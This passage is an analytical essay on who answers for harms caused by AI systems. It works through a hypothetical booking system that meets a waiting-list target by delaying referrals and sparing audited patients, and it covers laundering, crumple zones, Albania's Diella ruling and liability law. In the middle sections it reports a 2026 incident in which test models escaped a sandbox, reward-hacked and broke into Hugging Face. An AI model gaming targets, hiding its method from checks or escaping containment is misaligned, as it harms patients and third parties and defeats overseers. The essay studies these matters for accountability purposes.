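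The case is different if the official had to deploy the system. Suppose a legally binding referendum ordered the ministry to use AI. The minister did not make that choice, so tracing responsibility back seems to lead to the voters instead of her. Thompson's treatment of "I had no choice" suggests that she is responsible too. He says that the regulators responsible for oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico may have had to allow the greater risks of deep water, but they had the authority to demand that the companies spend more on safety. The minister may similarly have had to buy a system, but the law probably left her to decide which one, what limits to set and how many people would watch it. The vote does not excuse her if she set no limits.

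In an extreme case, the law might name the product and the launch date and forbid the ministry to add any conditions. The minister could warn parliament, break the law, or resign and be replaced by someone who might be less careful. If she gave a clear warning and then obeyed, most of the fault for the launch would lie with whoever drafted the law, and perhaps some with voters who had read it. If she could veto the launch, she would not have this excuse. Such a veto power also affects the formal question of whether everyone in a chain of decisions can be blameless.

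### Officials who hide behind the system

Some officials have no good excuse but use an automated system to avoid giving an account of themselves. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, after the way criminals hide illegal cash by mixing it with the takings of an honest business. On their definition, a person launders her agency when:

1. she is morally responsible for some area of activity;
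2. she ensures that a process, person or organisation has a causal role in it;
3. she openly or implicitly presents what that other party does as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. this obscures how far she herself caused the results;
5. as a result, she fails to account adequately for events she is responsible for.

Their basic example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do it but wants to avoid a row, so she appoints a committee of people she knows will abolish it. When the subject's supporters complain, she tells them that the committee decided. In a second version, she can still predict the result but sets up the committee because she believes in sharing decisions. Here she launders nothing, because she only has to account for setting up the committee, and she can do that honestly.

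The minister, unlike the chair, did not know what would happen, but Rubel and colleagues think laundering can occur without a plan. In 2017 journalists at ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target users in a category called "Jew hater", and that its software suggested more categories to enlarge the audience. Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, replied that Facebook had "never intended or anticipated" such a use. Rubel and colleagues have no doubt this was true. They still count her reply as laundering because it did not explain why Facebook had built a system that sold advertising with so little supervision.

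The minister would be doing the same if she told parliament that the schedule was objective and the software had set it. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick once said of its higher fares at busy times, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues object that Uber itself defines the busy periods and uses them to get drivers onto the road. A ministry that attributes waiting times to "demand" similarly leaves out its own target. If the minister instead explains what she asked the system to do and what she checked, she isn't laundering anything, though she may still have been reckless.

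The definition of "laundering" requires neither bad faith nor software. The word is harsh for an official who sincerely thinks that the software is the explanation, but Parliament lacks a proper account whether or not she is sincere. An official who answers every question about the delays with "the people voted for this" could also be using the referendum to hide her own decisions about how to carry out the result.

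### People who take the blame for the system

Blame can also fall on someone who had very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. But the operators could not see from the control room how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank, and had to infer it from a wrong reading. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut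 down the reactor.

Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. Two of the three had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft, which gave them little practice at handling such an emergency. Airbus, the manufacturer, had begun replacing the sensors on that model but had not yet replaced those on this plane. Elish argues that control has spread to designers, managers and computers, while responsibility has stayed with the person at the controls. An American aviation rule has for decades made the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Elish does not claim that operators in such cases do nothing wrong.

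The hospital manager could end up in the same position. Suppose the ministry requires him to approve the schedule every Monday. He has an hour to look through ten thousand bookings and cannot see the referrals that never reached his hospital, but his signature will be on every schedule when the scandal breaks.

A counterexample that Elish discusses suggests the manager might escape blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, but blame fell mainly on the manufacturer and its software. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and the technicians' only sign that something was wrong was patients' reports of pain. The delayed referrals also came to light slowly, and the manager had even less warning because the system picked patients who were unlikely to complain. But the Therac-25 plainly malfunctioned,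 whereas the booking system reached its target, so people who want to call the system a success will need to blame the harm on something else.

Agency laundering and moral crumple zones are opposite errors. Laundering lets someone with real control avoid explaining how she used it, while a crumple zone puts the blame on someone who had little control. Both can happen in one scandal, for example if the minister praises the software's neutrality and then dismisses the manager who approved the schedule. Correcting one error can make the other worse. A rule that a named person must sign every schedule makes it harder to blame the machine, but it also creates a convenient scapegoat. Sympathy for operators may help a minister who claims that she was only an operator. Thompson's approach gives some protection against both errors because it bases blame on what each person caused, could have known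 and could have changed.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania gave a ministerial title to Diella, an AI system whose task was to oversee public procurement. Channels TV's *Experts Question Albania’s AI-Generated Minister* reports that the prime minister, Edi Rama, claimed public tenders would now be "100 percent free of corruption".

President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree on 12 September and the cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) explains that the disputed parts made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, Rama relied on this when he gave Diella the floor in parliament, saying that the decree had made the system part of his own responsibilities.

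Making the prime minister responsible resembles both the hierarchical model and Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance. But Thompson wants overseers to be independent as well as knowledgeable, and a prime minister who has promised perfect results has good reason not to look for failures. Rama's promise is also the kind that can help an official launder his agency. The decree counts against that charge because it openly names the person responsible, but the charge would be fair if Rama answered questions about a suspicious tender by pointing to Diella's neutrality.

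Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the disputed provisions. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the prime minister a responsibility that appears in neither the constitution nor any law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. In its announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court said that using AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order of public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers.

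The court found that the challenge to the decree about a virtual minister fitted none of the three kinds of review it considered. It can review general rules, but it held that these provisions affected only the prime minister and did not themselves create any powers or institutions. It can settle disputes between branches of the state over their powers, but these MPs were not a party to one and had not shown that anybody had infringed a power of their own. It can also decide whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but there was no office-holder to examine.

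The court published its full reasoning on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), which quotes passages from it, the court regards Diella as a tool for processing data in public tenders. The court says the program has no legal capacity and cannot act independently, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. The court also says Diella is not a ministry, which would have its own structure, property and legal responsibility. Aleksi's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), published by the public broadcaster, adds that creating the platform is within the prime minister's powers. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented, arguing that the court should have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

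The court's general statement and its decision are consistent if Diella only processes data. In that case, nobody has transferred accountability to it, and the officials who award contracts remain as answerable as before. But if those officials accept every recommendation without checking it, Diella is in effect awarding the contracts, whatever its legal status.

The court did not have to decide how closely officials must check the system's work, or whether the prime minister answers for a bad award he could not have foreseen. It also did not decide whether the president had intruded on the powers of other institutions, because it held that these MPs could not bring that complaint. A company that unfairly lost a contract could learn from the decree that Rama is responsible for Diella, but not whether he would have to explain the decision, pay compensation or resign.

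## The view that developers answer because they built the system that chose

On this view, the developer answers for the delayed referrals because it built the booking system that chose to delay them. Before the minister signed anything, the developer had shaped how the system would choose its methods by deciding what the training would reward and what the system would refuse to do.

### What the developer knew and controlled

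Developers train an AI system by rewarding results, and it picks up tendencies that nobody wrote into it. This is a reason to look at the developer first, though a developer might also offer it as an excuse. A system rewarded only for lowering a number will probably learn whatever methods lower it, and the people who designed the rewards could have penalised the harmful ones.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, argues that the leading developers have exclusive control over design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. "Exclusive" is too strong for the waiting-list case, because the ministry chose the target and decided what the system could access, though it had no say in the training. An article on the legal site Lawfare adds that AI is so opaque and complex that people other than the developer can hardly detect or fix its defects. The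 developer could test the booking system on thousands of simulated hospitals before any patient depended on it, and can see how the system behaves for other customers.

Prevention is also cheaper at that stage, because a developer can correct a harmful tendency once for every hospital, whereas otherwise each buyer has to discover it separately. Many legal scholars think the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that gives them a reason to avoid it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) similarly argues that a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks before release. Commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability suits AI because its harms will often be traceable to particular systems and the people behind them. That is doubtful here, because a patient whose illness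 got worse may never learn that software was involved.

The developer also profits. If the ministry paid it according to how far the lists fell, it earned more for every hidden patient. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries. A developer that told patients the ministry could have checked the schedule would be making a similar excuse. But Google both built the system and put its output in front of the public, so the ruling does not settle how a developer and a separate customer should divide liability.

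The developer's profit and its ability to prevent harm at low cost are reasons to make it pay even if it was very careful, but they don't show that it was to blame. Blame depends on what its engineers knew. Suppose they saw the system meet targets in tests by dropping difficult cases from the count. If they kept quiet because a sale was close, they are plainly at fault. If they put a warning in the test report, the ministry shares the fault, though a vague sentence deep in an appendix shifts very little of it. Engineers who never looked for such shortcuts resemble the minister who never asked, but they have a worse excuse because looking is part of their job. They have a good excuse only if they searched hard and found nothing.

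### What the ministry could have done

The developer's best reply is that the ministry wrote the target, which counted the people on the waiting list but ignored the sick people waiting to join it. The ministry also connected the software to the referral system, though it could have chosen not to. A company that sells one model to thousands of customers may know nothing about how a particular country counts its queues.

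Lawfare gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate. Holding only the developer accountable makes little sense in such a case, and making such users liable can deter them from taking foolish risks. A ministry that had read a clear warning would be in the doctor's position. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would shift liability towards a deployer that substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The ministry did neither, because it used the product for the purpose it was sold for.

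The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to disclaim responsibility and shift it to smaller companies that can't test or repair the underlying model. A health ministry, by contrast, can hire testers and refuse a clause it dislikes. If it accepted the risk in return for a lower price, it has a weak complaint against the developer. The patients did not sign the contract, so the clause should not affect what the ministry or the developer owes them.

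It is harder to say which methods the ministry should have forbidden. A hospital that hires a booking clerk doesn't have to tell him not to hide sick people's letters, but it does have to tell him which clinics treat children. Similarly, it seems fair to expect the developer to make its system respect limits that anyone would take for granted, and the customer to supply limits that depend on local facts. By this test, the delays were mainly the developer's failure. The test works badly for a simple scheduling program that only rearranges dates to make a number smaller. Such a program can't be trained to have ordinary decency, so somebody has to restrict what it can change, and the ministry was in a better position to do that.

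### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident left an unusually full record of what a developer knew before its system did harm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company wanted to know how capable its models were so that it could design suitable safeguards before releasing them. It had therefore switched off some of its usual safeguards and placed the models in a closed environment.

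The models escaped from that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, stresses that nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The damage appears to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

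OpenAI built the models, chose the task and ran the system, so there was no customer to share responsibility with. No voters were involved, and no government had ordered the test. The incident is relevant to whether a developer should expect a system to pursue a legitimate goal by forbidden means, but it cannot show how to divide fault between a developer and a ministry.

OpenAI had reason to expect that a model might cheat by going outside the test. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that ExploitGym's designers had restricted internet access to prevent this. OpenAI had given the designers feedback on the test. OpenAI's later technical report describes reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, as a common problem in training and testing.

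The same report lists more specific warnings. On 8 May an AI agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried to get around the block on internet access. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and a team at the company had noticed some forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service and it failed. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

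OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of agents messaging one another. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. One team saw something odd and another judged it safe to continue, while the people with the most authority did not fully understand the situation. An outsider could fairly hold the company responsible without being able to name the employee who should have stopped the test.

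OpenAI brought in outside experts and published a long account of its mistakes. This is more explanation than many organisations give. It still falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, because advisers a company brings in can criticise it but can't fine it or close a laboratory.

The safeguards were off, which limits the comparison with a product on sale. OpenAI says the protections in its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it is unclear whether they would notice referrals moving slowly through a hospital. After the break-in, OpenAI said it had added monitoring that looks at an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone. Stephen Casper of Harvard told *Scientific American* that this should be standard. In the waiting-list case, monitoring each step alone could miss a pattern of 2,000 late referrals among patients who seldom complain,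 because each one looks like an ordinary delay.

### Whether the system "went rogue"

Newspapers described the OpenAI agents as having gone rogue. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes two experts who disagree about whether that is the right word. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", and that it cheated to do so. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means only that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. In his view, hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task, so the agent did not simply do what it was told.

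Woodward and Hobbhahn agree on nearly all the facts. Woodward is describing the goal, which the agent pursued faithfully, and Hobbhahn is describing the limits that OpenAI took for granted. For OpenAI the choice of words changes little, because it set the goal and was also responsible for the limits. In the waiting-list case, the wording would affect whom people hold responsible. If the booking system "did what it was asked", they would hold the ministry responsible for what it asked. If it "went rogue", they would hold the developer responsible, or decide that the machine escaped everybody's control and no one is to blame. Both descriptions are partly true of the delays, so neither the ministry nor the developer can clear itself by choosing the one it prefers.

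OpenAI's case was one of several. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models during security tests, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Intent and carelessness in the law

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police and other authorities before it knew whose system was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he had no plans to sue, so no court has answered the main legal questions.

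The principal US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally get into computers without permission. The British Computer Misuse Act of 1990 also requires intent. OpenAI's staff did not intend their models to enter Hugging Face's systems, and a court could not convict the models because they are not people. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

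Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor might still have a case. One part of the US statute covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Running a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off could count as reckless. But recklessness applies there only to the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the entry. They also cite the 1991 ruling that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. Morris, however, deliberately released his program onto other people's machines, while OpenAI meant to keep its models contained.

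The waiting-list system didn't hack anything, because the ministry had given it access to the bookings, but the requirement of intent matters beyond hacking. If a law punishes only people who intended an act, and an AI system chooses that act without anyone's knowledge, the law may have no one to punish. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

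Civil claims don't usually need intent. The patients could sue the developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. Foreseeability is getting easier to prove, because each public incident makes it harder for the next company to say it had no idea. Proving what precautions the company should have taken is still hard, because a young industry has few established ones. According to an article in Noema, US law generally makes AI developers liable only if they neglected well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told *Scientific American* that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal", which would help a company defend itself even if normal practice were poor. The patients would also need evidence from inside the company. A second briefing from the Future of Life Institute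 (2026) calls this an impossible burden when the relevant decisions are locked inside a few laboratories.

Under the third route, product liability, the patients would argue that the booking system was defective, but American courts are unsure whether an AI model counts as a product.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper that supports the law's principle, arguing that a system's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap. But a patient still has to win the rest of the case, and defendants can still argue that their conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share responsibility. In a waiting-list lawsuit, neither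 the developer nor the ministry could use the AI's autonomy as a defence, but the developer could blame the ministry's target and the ministry could blame the developer's training.

Some lawyers think existing law needs only a few changes to cope with AI. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI mostly fits traditional rules on civil wrongs. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises his view that the special problems are limited to complex systems and to systems whose benefits go to third parties. The booking system falls into both categories. Even if it helps a hundred thousand patients, its developer collects only a fee, so making the developer pay for every injury might discourage it from selling a system that does far more good than harm. A ministry could address this by paying the developer more, as long as it knew what risk it was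 paying for.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that creators "are liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October the administration's AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents at once and remedy the harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough and that few precedents settle whether developers or users should pay. Lawsuits can replace rules only if injured people have a realistic chance of winning, and at present they are least likely to win when a system does something nobody requested.

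At the start of October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking, and a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). OpenAI could hardly deny knowing this, since it was measuring that ability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his own party and the White House.

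The bill replaces intent with something closer to negligence, but only for hacking, so it would do nothing for the waiting-list patients. Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, would probably help them more. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The patients would then not need to find out what the engineers knew, but they would also learn less about it, because a company that must pay either way has little reason to argue in court about its own conduct.

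Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Weil argues for three changes of his own in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026), Rossini still finds essential gaps, especially for the companies that develop models.

The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective system will be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but they must still show that the system was defective and caused the injury. The developer of the booking system could reply that a system that met its target was not defective, which brings back the dispute over whether it did what it was asked. The EU has withdrawn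 a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, as AIhub points out.

European regulators may also examine the break-ins themselves. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI Act. If the investigations go ahead, the companies will have to explain themselves to the Commission, which can fine them.

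### When the customer is a government

New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a share of their workers' tips. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, uses this example to introduce a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard, who compare AI systems to dogs under medieval English law. Low-risk systems with a clear owner are like Pomeranians, and the company or government agency behind them must correct mistakes and compensate people. A system that ranks emergency patients is more like a pit bull, so hospitals and manufacturers can be liable when it goes wrong. The waiting-list system is also in the pit bull category.

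The proposal assumes that an injured person can sue the owner, but governments often have some immunity. If the ministry were a US federal department, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 would let patients sue over its employees' carelessness, but not over decisions that involved policy judgement, which could well include the decision to hand the waiting lists to software. The Supreme Court has also ruled that the act allows only claims based on fault. A law like Trahan's might therefore make the developer liable but not the department.

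That would at least give the patients somebody to sue, but the developer would be paying partly for the ministry's badly written target, and the ministry would have less reason to write a better one. The developer would probably raise its price or ask the government to cover its losses. Taxpayers would still bear much of the cost, and no court would examine what the officials did. Governments can use their buying power to demand more care in advance. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill that would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet new standards for AI agents, meant to help organisations identify who is behind the agents on their networks.

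A developer can sometimes share the government's protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corporation* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Lower courts disagree about whether this defence covers civilian goods. Even if it does, it would probably not protect the developer of the booking system, because the ministry specified a result and left the method open. If officials had instead described the delays in the contract and the developer had built what they ordered, the patients might have nobody to sue, because the officials could call the scheme a policy judgement and the developer could say it had followed the specifications.

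## The view that no individual answers, and the proposal that the state answer instead

Suppose again that, in the waiting-list case, the minister took every reasonable precaution and the system hid its method by sparing the patients in the doctors' random sample. Suppose also that the developer searched hard for harmful shortcuts and found none. Then nobody wanted the harm, ignored a warning or failed to look, so the usual grounds for blaming voters, officials or developers are missing. Some philosophers conclude that no one is to blame in such cases.

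### The argument for a gap

Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. No human being had that control over the system's choice to delay referrals.
3. The system made the choice, but it is not a moral agent, so it cannot be to blame either.
4. So nobody is to blame for the delays.

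Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, supports the second premise with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, because everybody knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have prepared for that. Less familiar devices come with an operating manual, which gives the user control by listing what the machine will do. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns. Matthias imagines a tall office building whose lifts keep adjusting themselves to the traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer's program was sound, but the lifts had since changed its settings. Because they learn by trial and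 error, some errors are unavoidable.

Many of today's AI systems do not keep learning in this way once a customer is using them. But most modern AI is built on neural networks, programs that store what they have learned as a mass of numbers, and Matthias also argues that people can judge what such a network has learned only by giving it test cases and watching what it does. The doctors' sample was such a test, and the system passed it.

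Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. He argues that its designers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that it might attack the wrong people. Even without a warning, an autonomous weapon can make choices its designers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander who sent the aircraft is more closely connected to the deaths. Officers who order artillery fire accept that some shells will land in the wrong place, and they answer for the results. Sparrow thinks this comparison fits less well as weapons become more autonomous, because a shell doesn't choose its target. The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but he argues that nobody can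 punish a machine that cannot suffer.

Matthias concludes that modern societies cannot do without such machines and must find some new way to deal with the harm, whereas Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use them in war, because we owe even our enemies someone who takes responsibility for the decision to kill them. Sparrow objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and accepts that accidents sometimes do. A health ministry could reply that the delayed referrals were such an accident. It could say this once, but the harm would be hard to call exceptional after a third or fourth scheme had gone the same way.

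### The wish to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), points out that harm without a culprit causes two problems. The first is that nobody compensates the victims, which lawmakers can solve fairly easily by making someone pay without proof of fault or by setting up an insurance fund. The second is that people badly want to punish someone, but nobody deserves it. He cites experiments by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people tend to match punishment to how wrong an act was and how blameworthy the person was, even if they say they care more about deterrence. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause a larger share of its harm. If neither the robots nor their makers deserve punishment for that harm, people's desire to punish will go unsatisfied. Danaher calls this the retribution gap.

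The retribution gap can exist even when someone is to blame. Danaher thinks people deserve punishment only if they meant the harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent about it, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The procurement officer who agreed to pay the developer by the length of the list was careless, but few people would think she deserved prison for what happened to 2,000 patients. Dividing the blame among a large team of programmers leaves each with very little.

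A believer in retribution can say that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but he is concerned about what people may do when they want to punish someone and have no proper target. The hospital manager would be a convenient target, because the manager's signature is on every schedule.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this debate has concentrated on one of four gaps, which they call the culpability gap. If the argument above is sound, the careful version of the waiting-list case has a culpability gap.

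They also describe a moral accountability gap, in which people become less able to explain their conduct to each other. Their example is a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because software produced it. A family doctor is in much the same position when a patient asks why the specialist has not written. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. For two years the ministry could explain its target and its tests, but not why a particular patient was waiting. This gap may close once somebody finds the records.

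The last is the active responsibility gap. People who build or use AI may not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. The careful version shows no sign of this gap. In the original version it may be the most serious of the four, since the engineers were thinking about shorter lists and the managers thought referrals were someone else's job.

*Responsibility Gaps* objects that the four gaps are separate problems with separate solutions, and that grouping them invites confusion. Software that explained its choices might help the ministry answer questions but still leave nobody to blame. That is true, but it is also a good reason to tell the gaps apart. A ministry that can do nothing about the culpability gap can still train its managers and keep records that parliament can read.

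### Whether control over the launch is enough

The minister controlled whether the system would make the choice, even though nobody controlled what it chose. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that this kind of control is enough for moral responsibility. In its main example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not steer at that moment, but she knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive anyway. The same reasoning applies to the drunken captain. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon likewise knows that it may kill civilians, even if he can't say when or where.

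Whether the driver is to blame depends largely on why she should have stayed at home. If her doctors had cleared her to drive after ten years without a seizure, most people would call the accident bad luck. The careful minister seems more like a driver who had been cleared.

Both sides use the example of child soldiers. Sparrow says that nobody is responsible when armed children kill civilians, because commanders do not control what the children do and the children do not fully understand it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* says the officer who armed the child is plainly responsible. The chapter seems right about the officer, but arming a child is wrong whatever happens next, and launching well-tested hospital software isn't. The example shows that someone who wrongly starts a process can be to blame for results they no longer control, but it does not show this about someone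 who was right to start it.

The chapter concedes that there may be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. It uses "responsible" in a fairly weak sense, for someone who is a fair candidate for punishment but may turn out to deserve none. The careful minister is responsible in that sense because she is the right person to question, though the questioning may clear her.

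Other sceptics think that people find gaps because they look only for someone to blame. *Responsibility Gaps* reports Daniel Tigard's suggestion that other practices, such as asking people for their reasons, can deal with some apparent gaps. Sebastian Köhler and co-authors treat a gap as a mismatch. On that view, a sceptic can deny a gap by arguing either that the minister deserves more blame than she first appears to or that the case calls for less than the public demands. In a 2022 article, Peter Königs asks defenders of gaps to say more precisely when gaps occur and why they would matter.

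These replies work well for the original case, in which several people were careless. In the careful version, they establish that the minister owes an explanation but give the public no good reason to condemn her. Whether that counts as a gap depends partly on how the term is defined.

### Whether the machine adds anything

Llorca Albareda (2024) argues in *Uncovering the Gap* that AI has not created a new kind of responsibility gap. If an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should think of it and the people around it as a responsible group. If it is not a moral agent, or is one that cannot bear responsibility, we are left with the old problem of many hands. A longer article, *Uncovering the gap* (2025), defends the same two alternatives.

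This fits a national waiting-list system rather well, because hundreds of people had some part in it, but it fits small cases less well. A doctor who works alone might train a simple scheduling program on her own patients' records and test it carefully, and the program might still find a way to hide sick people from her. Only one person was involved, so there is no problem of many hands. A receptionist who hid the same patients would be to blame, but the program is not. Johannes Himmelreich's test is whether a human being would have been responsible for doing the same thing. By that test, the machine created a responsibility gap here.

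Llorca Albareda allows that AI has some features of its own. It gives people new things to be responsible for, such as the huge collections of data behind a system and the criteria used to train it. AI systems are also becoming more common and are used in more places. So even if the gap is old, governments may run into it much more often.

### Blaming the system itself

Most philosophers in this debate deny that today's AI systems can bear responsibility. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the majority view that these systems lack freedom, the higher forms of intention and the ability to act for reasons.

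Sparrow puts more weight on suffering. We could stop a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us. Its suffering would have to be such that, if we later found it innocent, we should feel we had seriously wronged it. He doubts that any machine will meet this condition. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting worry about military robots the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

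*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* is more tentative about future machines. If a scientist replaced your nerve cells one at a time with microchips that did exactly the same job, it would be hard to say when you would stop feeling pain, or why. It therefore seems rash to say that a machine could never feel pain. But feeling pain is not enough for moral responsibility, since a dog feels pain and nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

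Danaher's further reason, given in 2016, was that successful programs such as chess computers did not work with anything much like beliefs or intentions. That reason is weaker now that AI systems can write out a plan and discuss the moral objections to it. It remains open whether a system that can state the case against delaying a sick person's referral understands that case in the way blame requires.

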